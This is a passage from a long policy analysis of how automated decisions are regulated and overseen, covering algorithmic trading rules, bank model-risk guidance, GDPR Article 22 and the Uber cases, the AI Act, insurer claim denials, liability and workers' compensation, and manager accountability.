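The European Union regulates the trading program itself. The FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the version that still applies in Britain, requires a firm to have a clear method for developing and testing a new or substantially changed algorithm before using it. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise the release. The firm must then monitor the program in real time, assess its own compliance every year and test whether its systems can handle twice their busiest traffic of the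 previous six months. This last test measures only capacity, so a program that sends foolish orders could still pass it.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how the EU's securities regulator interprets these rules. ESMA considers trading algorithmic if software chose the price, size or timing of an order, even if a trader approved it. Some firms had argued that having a trader approve each order made them exempt. A firm that buys its algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, firms also need "hard" blocks that stop an order, and ESMA strongly recommends "soft" blocks that only warn the trader.

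The briefing is non-binding, though the rules it interprets are law. ESMA wrote it after a 2024 review prompted by a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. The review found that most firms had automatic limits on their orders but set and managed them in very different ways, some of which were not robust.

US bank supervisors have less power over the models that banks use to approve loans or measure risk. They relied on guidance from 2011 until they replaced it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main idea, "effective challenge", in which experts who did not build a model look for its flaws. These experts need the skill to find problems, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. This check, called validation, generally comes before a model's first use. A bank that urgently needs a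 model can use it before validation, but should then limit its use or monitor it more closely. Once a model is in use, the bank compares its predictions with what happened and adjusts or rebuilds the model if they become less accurate.

The revision weakened this guidance in several ways. It dropped the expectation of an annual review, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The revised guidance is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for failing to follow it, although they can still act if poor management of models makes the bank unsafe or breaks a law. It also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC),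 which supervises national banks, promised a request for public comment on these systems.

| Rule | Before use | During use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Broker sets limits that block excessive or mistaken orders | Immediate trade reports, annual review, chief executive's certificate | Binding |
| EU rules on trading algorithms | Firm tests the program, and a named person authorises it | Live monitoring, retest after material changes, annual self-assessment | Binding |
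| US model-risk guidance | Experts who did not build the model validate it, with exceptions for urgent needs | Bank compares predictions with outcomes | Non-binding |

In all three, regulators see the work mostly afterwards, through the firm's records. Unlike a steamboat, which a boiler inspector had to approve, the software can run without outside approval. A regulator that required approval would need enough staff to examine every new version of every firm's programs, some of which change weekly. Automatic limits partly make up for the lack of prior approval because they work without an inspector.

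In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents, which the US government now calls "Super Intelligence". The framework suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more harm, however simple the technology, so a basic program that can make payments may need closer supervision than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework creates no new requirements, and banks need not use it to assess themselves, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

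Supervisors can still learn a lot by asking. A month earlier, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Khaleej Times, reported that the three main US bank regulators were asking banks what limits their AI agents had, whether people took part in key decisions and how the bank could shut an agent down.

### Expertise, capture and change

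Boiler inspectors poorly understood why boilers exploded. Many engineers believed that water inside an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. Government-funded researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia disproved this in the 1830s, partly by blowing up boilers in a quarry. But apart from the version in its journal, the institute printed only 500 copies of its report, and few people on the rivers read it. A government report of 1849 included long extracts and had a print run of 10,000. Langlois and colleagues think this research may have improved safety more than the inspections did. Nobody has measured the research's effect separately, but an inspector without such knowledge would not have known what to look for.

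Official experts could also be wrong. After 1852 the Treasury Department introduced a patented safety guard on the western rivers, and working engineers rebelled against it. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) treats the episode as a failure of scientific technology in the inspection service. A financial regulator has a harder problem, because the people who best understand a new AI model usually work for the company that built it or the bank that bought it.

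Hiring those people, or relying on their advice, increases the risk of capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. The $5 fee of 1838 was an obvious route to capture. Industry influence is harder to judge when a rule changes. The bank regulators say they revised the model-risk guidance in response to industry feedback and their own experience, and the new version is less demanding. That could reflect capture or a sensible decision to spare small banks from documenting harmless models. Senator Elizabeth Warren has attacked other recent policies that limit examiners' powers, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that she asked the regulators to withdraw these policies, which make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank, and warned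 that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

Capture can also make rules too strict. If a test costs €500,000, a bank with a million borrowers spends 50 cents per borrower, while a new lender with 10,000 borrowers spends €50. The large bank might well support the test because it burdens the new lender more. Marvel thought the steam mills supported the Factory Act for a similar reason.

An AI system can change after it passes inspection, a problem that boiler inspectors hardly had to face. A boiler wears out gradually, so a yearly test with a good safety margin catches most weak ones in time. But a supplier can replace the AI model behind a bank's loan software overnight, and a bank can change an agent's behaviour by editing a sentence in its instructions. Steptoe notes that the OCC's framework recognises this problem and that a single validation may not be enough for such systems.

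ESMA requires a new test after any material change, including retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a bank retests its loan software only when an update changes more than 5% of decisions. Ten updates that each change 1% would never trigger a test, but together they could change almost 10% of decisions. The bank can avoid this by comparing each new version with the one it last tested instead of the one it replaced. It would need to keep the tested version and run both versions on the same applications, which is easy for a credit model but difficult for an AI agent whose actions change the situation it is in.

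## Legal rights to a human decision

A regulator that inspects a bank's lending software may never look at a particular baker's loan application. A right to human review lets the baker demand that a person decide the case. The value of this right depends on which decisions trigger it, who does the review, what the reviewer can change, and what the baker can do if the bank ignores the request or gives the case only a cursory review.

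The person affected may also be better able than the software to recognise that a case is unusual. The EDPS warns that an automated system may keep deciding cases even when its results are very uncertain, because nobody designed it to refer them to a person. The baker knows that the tax bill was a one-off and can tell the reviewer.

### Bargaining over technology in Norway and Germany

Workers gained a collective say over software before most individuals had a right to human review of automated decisions. In the early 1970s the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard to study how planning and control systems would affect its members. Local "data agreements" followed, and in 1975 the national federations of unions and employers signed a general agreement. It required employers to tell workers about new systems early, in language non-specialists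 could understand, and let workers elect a "data shop steward" with access to the plans and documents. A 1977 law added a right for workers to take part in designing the systems that planned and controlled their work.

These rights let workers argue for changes but seldom let them block a system. Philip Kraft and Jørgen Bansler argued in 1994 that the Scandinavian movement behind such agreements had changed few ordinary workplaces. Morten Kyng, a Danish researcher who had taken part in the movement, disagreed. A steward who first saw a system when the supplier had nearly finished it could have changed little.

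In Germany, employees elect works councils to represent them at their workplace, and since 1972 an employer has needed the council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't plan to use it that way. If a call centre buys software that times every call, for example, the council can withhold its agreement until the employer promises to show supervisors only team averages. If the two sides can't agree, a board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. If the employer switches the software on without the council's agreement or a board decision, the council can ask a labour court to stop it. Employers must also consult the council before each dismissal, or the dismissal is void.

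The power has limits. In January 2024 a Hamburg court refused to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer could not see the data and so could not use it to monitor anyone. Fewer than a tenth of eligible workplaces have a council, although those that do mostly belong to large employers. Councils don't represent couriers who are genuinely self-employed.

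Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes (2019) found that works councils in German workplaces were associated with less digital technology on average, but with more where many employees did physically demanding work. This suggests that councils select among technologies rather than oppose them all, though workplaces with councils may also differ in other ways. Virginia Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady (2023) found that worker representatives at service companies in Germany and Norway had negotiated limits on the monitoring of individuals. Unlike a right to review, which helps only after the software has made a decision, such limits protect every employee from the day the system starts.

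### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right concerning decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's introduction gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

A firm may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A bank that qualifies for the contract exception can therefore let software refuse the baker and provide a reviewer only if the baker asks. Article 22 sets no minimum time for the review and no qualifications for the reviewer.

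A business can split a decision so that nobody seems responsible for it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman known as OQ asked SCHUFA for her data. According to the CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in protection, because the lender, which supposedly made the decision, didn't have the explanation that SCHUFA was withholding.

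The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court observed that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (Cloisters, *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*). It also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it (Bristows, *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*).

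"Draws strongly" is a vague test, and a credit agency can't be sure whether its score meets the test without knowing how lenders use it. Suppose one lender refuses 98% of applicants with low scores and another refuses 55%. The same low score would almost certainly count as a decision at the first lender but perhaps not at the second.

In February 2025 the court strengthened the right to an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to a clear account of how the credit agency had used their data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If the agency claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much to disclose.

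Enforcing Article 22 can take years. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, the authority rejected the complaint in June 2020, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. The case then had to go back to the German court.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 to let firms rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would weaken what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change seems to have little support among governments, since EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text appeared to drop it. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments agreed on a position in October 2026, but that talks on a final text could not begin until the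 European Parliament had agreed on its own. Article 22 therefore remains in force unchanged.

### Was a person really involved?

The word "solely" gives firms a reason to add an employee who approves everything. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with this in April 2023, in a case brought by four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that software first checked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two employees on a risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to consider other facts too.

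The court decided that Uber had closed three of the accounts by automated means alone. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the result, and there was no sign that anyone had contacted the drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the employees worked in Kraków and that Uber could not show that their checks were much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the employees had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account.

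The court looked at what Uber's employees had done and did not accept the protocols alone as sufficient. But the interview could also become a formality if a firm held a five-minute call before every dismissal and never changed a decision. A record of how often calls changed the decision would be better evidence, although a low figure might only mean that the software was usually right.

The drivers mainly wanted information, which Uber had refused to provide, partly citing trade secrecy. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) notes that the court rejected this argument. In a parallel case on the same day, drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, sought their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", according to WageIndicator.

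In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with a ruling that drivers had won. The drivers' union, ADCU, reports penalties of €584,000 in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. An earlier order, made by an Amsterdam court in April 2021, went further and told Uber to restore the accounts of drivers in the UK within a week, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). But this was a default judgment, made without hearing Uber's defence.

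The United Kingdom has since put a similar test into law. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. An employee who approves every output should therefore not count. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act doesn't specify how much time or skill the involvement requires, though ministers can add detail by regulation.

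The same Act also removed the general prohibition, with effect from February 2026. A British firm can now automate most significant decisions on almost any lawful ground, with tighter limits where it uses sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about the decision and let them object, contest it and obtain human intervention. A firm that fails the British test must therefore offer a review, while one that fails the EU test may have broken the law by automating the decision.

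### Couriers and the Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and provide a contact person to discuss it with the worker. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

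The Directive also protects the people who oversee the software. They must have the competence, training and authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Australia's Robodebt staff, who had targets for the number of debt notices, had no comparable protection. The Directive's rights generally cover self-employed couriers as well as employees.

Many couriers may turn out to be employees. The Directive presumes employment where the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise, according to Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). The European Commission estimates that one in five platform workers has the wrong employment status, as Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports.

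The 27 governments had to put the Directive into national law by 2 December 2026, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of it, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a report by the Hungarian news site 444. In late November, Human Rights Watch found that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. France's labour minister had admitted that the country would be late, so the courier in Lyon still has to rely mainly on Article 22.

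The Commission can take governments to court if they are late in implementing the Directive. In 2025 the CJEU fined Germany €34 million for delays in implementing a separate directive on whistle-blowers. But rushing could also produce a bad law. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute sees a serious risk that the Czech government will use the Directive to weaken labour law in other sectors, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026).

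Spain's 2021 "rider law" made food couriers employees and set rules on the use of algorithms. EUobserver's *EU gig-workers still exploited, despite landmark laws* reports that Just Eat began employing its couriers directly, while the market leader, Glovo, kept treating them as self-employed until 2025 despite fines and court rulings. Glovo's parent company says it always followed the rules. If Glovo's model was cheaper, as seems likely, adapting first put Just Eat at a disadvantage for four years.

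### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The GDPR gives rights to the person affected, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act imposes duties on the companies that build "high-risk" systems. These companies must design each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires firms that use these systems to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

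Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness, set prices or assess risk in life and health insurance, or help employers recruit, monitor and dismiss people. Article 14 requires human oversight of these systems, but it does not require a person to approve each decision. A bank might comply by having an officer monitor the lending software and intervene when something looks wrong. Article 14 also does not entitle a rejected loan applicant to a new decision, although the Act elsewhere provides a right to an explanation.

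Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, criticise how the Act divides oversight between the builder and the user of a system. They also find that it lacks rules on how the organisation should support oversight and how long oversight should last. They warn that the explanations meant to help overseers can make them rely on the system too much.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date for credit, insurance and employment systems to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For systems built into products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that lawmakers delayed the duties because technical standards were late and national authorities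 were slow to prepare. The new dates are fixed, so further delays to the standards won't automatically change them.

The Act will cover a private firm's system already in use on the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 and leaves its design alone could avoid Article 14 for years, while a rival that installs one in January 2028 has to comply. Firms still have a reason to prepare because the amendment kept the requirement for competent overseers, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out.

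### When a doctor signs 50 denials a minute

US health insurance shows how little a required signature can achieve. In 2023 ProPublica reported on a system at the insurer Cigna that checked each claim against the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If they didn't match, a doctor could reject the claim without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

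Cigna spent about 100 hours reviewing claims that would have taken 30,000 hours at six minutes each. The company replied that its claims review system sped up payment for routine procedures and that patients had already received the care when it reviewed their claims. Those patients could still be left with the bill, however.

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long an elderly patient will need care after leaving hospital. The news site STAT reported that managers wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the tool's predictions. If the tool predicted 20 days, an employee who approved 21 would exceed the prediction by 5%. UnitedHealth says that the tool only guides its staff and that doctors make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs claim that patients who appeal win about 90% of the time, but that only 0.2% appeal.

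In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but let those for breach of contract and bad faith proceed. The next month a federal judge in California allowed part of a similar case against Cigna to go ahead. Neither ruling decided whether the allegations were true.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on the grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other health professional who is competent in the clinical issue must make that decision and consider the patient's own medical history. The law doesn't cover health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law governs those plans.

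California had already required a doctor or other qualified professional to make such denials, and at Cigna a doctor signed every one. The more useful addition is probably the duty to consider the individual patient, which would be hard to fulfil in a 1.2-second review. But someone has to find out how long the reviews take, and patients can't tell that from a denial letter.

The Californian and EU rules cover the five conditions for meaningful oversight unevenly:

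| Condition | AI Act | Platform Work Directive | California's SB 1120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Overseers can understand the system's limits and output | Worker can discuss the facts with a contact person | Reviewer considers the patient's own history |
| Time | No minimum | Enough staff, but no minimum per case | No minimum per case |
| Competence | Required | Required | Licence and relevant expertise |
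| Authority | Overseers can disregard or reverse the output | Overseers can override decisions | Only the professional may deny care |
| Incentive | Not covered | No punishment for overriding | Not covered |

Lawmakers could require firms to publish how long reviews take and how often reviewers change the decision, instead of setting a minimum review time. A fixed minimum would be crude, since some claims are simple and a reviewer could leave a file open without reading it.

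### How often reviews help, and what they cost

Firms don't have to publish how many people ask for a review under Article 22 or how often those requests succeed. US insurers report more, and the health research organisation KFF has analysed their figures, but these cover all denials, whether or not software played a part.

In 2023, insurers that run private plans under Medicare, the public programme for older people, denied 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials. About 96 of every 1,000 denials were therefore reversed at least partly.

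People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and an insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor has sent a missing document, so the high success rate doesn't mean that four-fifths of all denials were wrong. But even if only a fifth of the other 883 denials were wrong, about 177 mistakes would stand, nearly twice as many as the appeals corrected. In the federally run marketplaces for people who buy their own insurance, patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and insurers reversed 44% of the denials they appealed.

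Reviews change outcomes for many people who ask for them, but few people ask. Some don't know they can, and others are too ill or can't wait. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal denials made through its system. If nearly everyone accepts the first decision, an insurer can save money on wrongful denials even if it loses most appeals.

The low number of requests also keeps down the cost of providing human reviews. If a bank refuses 3,000 applications a day and pays reviewers €40 an hour, spending six minutes on each refusal would cost €12,000 a day. If only 5% of the refused applicants ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, the daily cost is €3,000. Those applicants get five times as much review time as they would if every refusal were reviewed, but the other 2,850 get no human review.

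Lawmakers may underestimate the cost of human oversight. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that oversight would cost the user of a high-risk system €5,000 to €8,000 a year. At €40 an hour, €8,000 pays for 200 hours, which is enough for 2,000 six-minute reviews, or about eight per working day. A large lender would need to spend far more to review just the applications it refuses.

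### Requiring evidence instead of a person

The experiments with recruiters, bankers and students give good reason to doubt that a person will improve the decision, which is the assumption behind laws that require human decisions. In a 2022 paper, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to do what such policies require of them. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and show that its form of oversight works.

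An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, called for randomised trials of oversight as part of approving high-risk systems. It argued that if overseers couldn't correct a system's biases, nobody should use the system in that form. It acknowledged that oversight sometimes works, citing British child welfare staff who corrected an algorithm's mistakes.

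A bank could test its human reviewers on 2,000 refused applications for which experts have already established the right answer. Suppose 100 of the refusals are wrong. Reviewers working at their usual speed correct 40 but also overturn 60 of the 1,900 sound refusals, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 120. A second group, with more time and access to the applicants' accounts, corrects 70 and wrongly overturns 20, which reduces the number to 50. Both groups would satisfy a law that merely requires human review, but only the second reduces the number of errors. A regulator might still give the two kinds of error different weight, since a wrongful refusal mostly hurts the applicant and a bad loan mostly hurts the bank.

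Reviewers may be more careful during a trial if they know they are being tested, so the bank would still need to plant errors in their everyday work. As with other approval tests, a software update could make a trial's result outdated, and small lenders might have to share the cost. If reviewers turn out to make decisions worse, the best response may be to remove them and keep the software.

Corrêa and colleagues describe two reasons besides accuracy to want a human decision: someone should be answerable for the result, and a person can respond with empathy to circumstances that a fixed standard ignores. A trial of accuracy would not measure either benefit. A courier who loses an account may want to explain the circumstances to someone who can change the decision, even if the software is right more often than that person.

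Regulators could require evidence for the routine checks that firms carry out voluntarily, and reserve the right to a hearing for decisions that deprive people of their income, home or medical care. There would be fewer hearings, so each could last longer. Firms could use the mistakes found to choose which similar cases to reopen, including those of people who never complained.

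## Making people and firms answer for automated decisions

A right to human review costs a firm little if few people use it. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, gives the firm a reason to prevent mistakes even when nobody asks for a review. Suppose a bank can hire reviewers for €50,000 a year each. The first would prevent wrongful refusals that cost applicants €200,000 a year, the second would prevent another €90,000 of harm, and the third another €40,000. If the bank must fully compensate every applicant it wrongly refuses, it hires two reviewers, because a third would cost €10,000 more than the harm prevented. If it expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm, it hires none, because even the first would save it only €40,000.

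Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. William Landes and Richard Posner define this as taking every precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent, according to *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000). Under strict liability, the firm pays whether or not it was careless. Both rules should lead the bank to hire two reviewers, but under negligence a court has to work out how much harm a third reviewer would have prevented, while strict liability leaves that calculation to the bank. Strict liability also makes the bank pay for mistakes that two reviewers miss, so the bank may decide not to automate its riskiest loans.

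Liability has less effect on a firm that could not pay for the damage. Suppose a firm with €10 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a €100 million loss. The expected harm is €1 million a year, but the firm can lose only its €10 million, so its own expected loss is €100,000. It would turn down a €300,000 safeguard even if that safeguard removed the danger. Knight Capital's losses in 2012 were so large that it survived only because investors put in $400 million within days.

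A firm may also pay nothing if each victim loses very little. Drivers who pay €2 too much for a tank of petrol won't sue, even if a million of them together lose €2 million. A regulator or a group lawsuit can combine their claims, but someone has to notice the overcharge first.

In other cases, nobody can trace the harm to its source. The baker may not know whether the bank refused the loan because of a credit agency's error, a flaw in the vendor's model or the bank's own threshold. Courts that can trace only some of the harm have to charge more than the damage in the cases they do trace, as with the fine in the game between two banks. A penalty that large is more likely to exceed what the firm can pay.

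A new EU directive on defective products makes claims easier to prove for products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. But it won't help the baker, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses.

### Workers' compensation

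Injured workers in the United States faced similar obstacles around 1900. A worker had to prove that the employer's negligence had caused the accident. The employer could still avoid paying by showing that the worker had known of the danger when taking the job, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the worker had also been careless. Witnesses often worked for the same employer and feared losing their jobs. A final decision could take four years, and most families needed money immediately, so they settled.

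Fishback and Kantor combined surveys of fatal accidents and found that, on average, about 43% of the victims' families received nothing from the employer. The average payment, counting the families who got nothing, was a little over half a year's earnings. These figures don't prove that employers usually evaded the law, because employers were at fault in less than half of the cases in the accident data the two economists collected. Courts that applied the rules strictly might have left even more families with nothing. Reformers objected to the rules themselves, because many accidents were nobody's fault.

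In 1916 a piece of slate fell from the roof of a Virginia coal mine and killed Jim Hurd, a miner. The company's lawyers expected to lose in court because the company was responsible for the roof in that part of the mine, according to Fishback and Kantor's *Framing the Issues* (2000). Hurd's brother demanded $8,000, and the family eventually accepted $2,500. Under the law in force three years later, the family would have had to show little more than that Hurd died at work to receive $100 for the funeral and half of his wages, up to $10 a week, for 300 weeks.

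Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states, including Virginia, adopted workers' compensation. Fishback lists Mississippi as the last state to adopt it, in 1948. Employers had to pay for accidents at work regardless of fault, usually up to two-thirds of lost wages, and workers gave up the right to sue for negligence. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) estimates that payments for accidents, as a share of wages, rose by 75% to 200%.

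Employers and workers shared this cost. Wages of non-union workers in coal mining and lumber fell as benefits rose, while union members were better able to protect their pay. Even workers who paid for their own benefits probably gained, because few had been able to buy enough accident insurance. Families in states with generous benefits kept less in savings.

Workers' compensation laws passed so widely partly because workers, employers and insurers all expected to benefit. Workers wanted dependable payments, and employers wanted to escape unpredictable jury awards as states removed their legal defences. Insurers expected to sell more policies, though they fought proposals for state-run insurance. *Epilogue. Lessons from the Origins of Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) contrasts this coalition with the campaign for no-fault car insurance in the 1970s. Lawyers who handled injury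 claims fiercely opposed no-fault insurance, and only 16 states adopted it.

The effect of workers' compensation on safety depended on the industry. James Chelius found that deaths from machinery accidents fell after states adopted it. A later analysis by David Buffum also pointed to a fall, but in some versions it was small enough to be due to chance. But in coal mining, Fishback found that the laws were associated with a 28% higher death rate, and Buffum found a 19% higher rate.

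Fishback and Kantor suggest that the cost of supervision explains the difference. A factory foreman could check on 60 workers in about two hours and fit guards to dangerous machines. A mine supervisor needed a whole day to visit 60 miners in scattered underground rooms, where the roof could become unsafe after the supervisor left. Miners earned more by loading coal faster, and with compensation guaranteed, they had less reason to stop and prop up the roof. Mine owners could have hired many more supervisors, but paying the extra claims was cheaper. Better reporting of deaths may explain part of the increase.

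A bank that had to compensate every wrongly refused applicant might make the same choice as the mine owners. It would probably correct errors that a reviewer can spot by comparing two documents, and pay compensation for those that only a long investigation would reveal. The applicants would at least receive money, which they would not get from a fine or a rule requiring human review.

### Managers who answer in person

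A firm can treat compensation and fines as a cost of doing business and pass them on to customers, but a manager can't pass on the loss of their career. The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later covered most financial firms, requires each firm to name the senior person responsible for each important area. The regulator can fine or ban that person if the firm breaks a rule and the regulator can show that they did not take "reasonable steps" to prevent the breach. The firm is not allowed to pay the manager's fine.

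Regulators have already used the regime to penalise a manager who relied on a supplier's software. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial safety, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the supplier was ready.

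The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, asked its executive director Sheldon Mills to examine whether such rules will still work as AI takes over more decisions. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles for people. An operator uses AI as a tool, a collaborator works alongside it, and a consultant receives its recommendations and decides. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared, and an observer watches it act within set limits.

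Mills thinks the regime works well in the first three roles. Oversight becomes harder when people only approve the AI's actions, and harder still when they only observe, because a manager may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. The difficulty begins while a person still approves every action, which fits the evidence that reviewers often approve without looking closely.

The review would still hold managers accountable, even for model behaviour they don't directly control. No participating firm asked to change this principle. Mills also thinks personal accountability could slow an AI arms race, since a firm chasing growth might simply budget for fines. The review recommends that the FCA explain what "reasonable steps" means for more autonomous systems and expect firms to keep testing them after launch.

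It doesn't say how much testing would be enough, and the FCA's board has to decide which recommendations to adopt. In November 2026, David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that newly published FCA findings on good and bad AI practice also revealed little about what the regulator expects (Rundle, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). A manager who doesn't know what counts as reasonable may avoid useful software, or collect signatures and reports that would look good in an investigation but do little to catch errors.

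### When blame lands on the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming this person protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

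One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that height, let the aircraft stall. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes, but Elish argues that automation had reduced their practice and then returned control to them in an emergency.

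From 1999, people who ran British Post Office branches had to use accounting software called Horizon, which sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Their contracts made them responsible for missing money, but they could not inspect the central records that might have revealed the software's errors. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. In 2019 a High Court judge found that faults in the software could have caused the shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions.

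A senior manager at a bank usually has far more power than a Post Office branch manager, and can hire reviewers, lower a lending limit or refuse to launch a system. But if a supplier can change the underlying model without the manager's knowledge, the manager may be answerable for a system they don't understand, which the tracing condition rules out.

The FCA could reduce this danger by judging managers on what they could have found out and changed. It could also hold the firm responsible when no individual deserves the blame. After Knight Capital's failure, for example, the SEC charged the company, not the technician who left the old code on one server.

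### Records that firms can't rewrite

The Post Office branch managers had trouble defending themselves partly because their accuser and its supplier held the evidence. The US government faced a milder version of this problem with the railways. From 1887 the Interstate Commerce Commission could demand annual reports, but each company kept its books in its own way. Suppose a railway earned $10 million and spent $7 million on ordinary running costs and $2 million on bridges. It could report a profit of $1 million by counting the bridges as a running cost, or $3 million by counting them as an investment. It might prefer the lower figure when arguing against a cut in fares and the higher one when selling shares.

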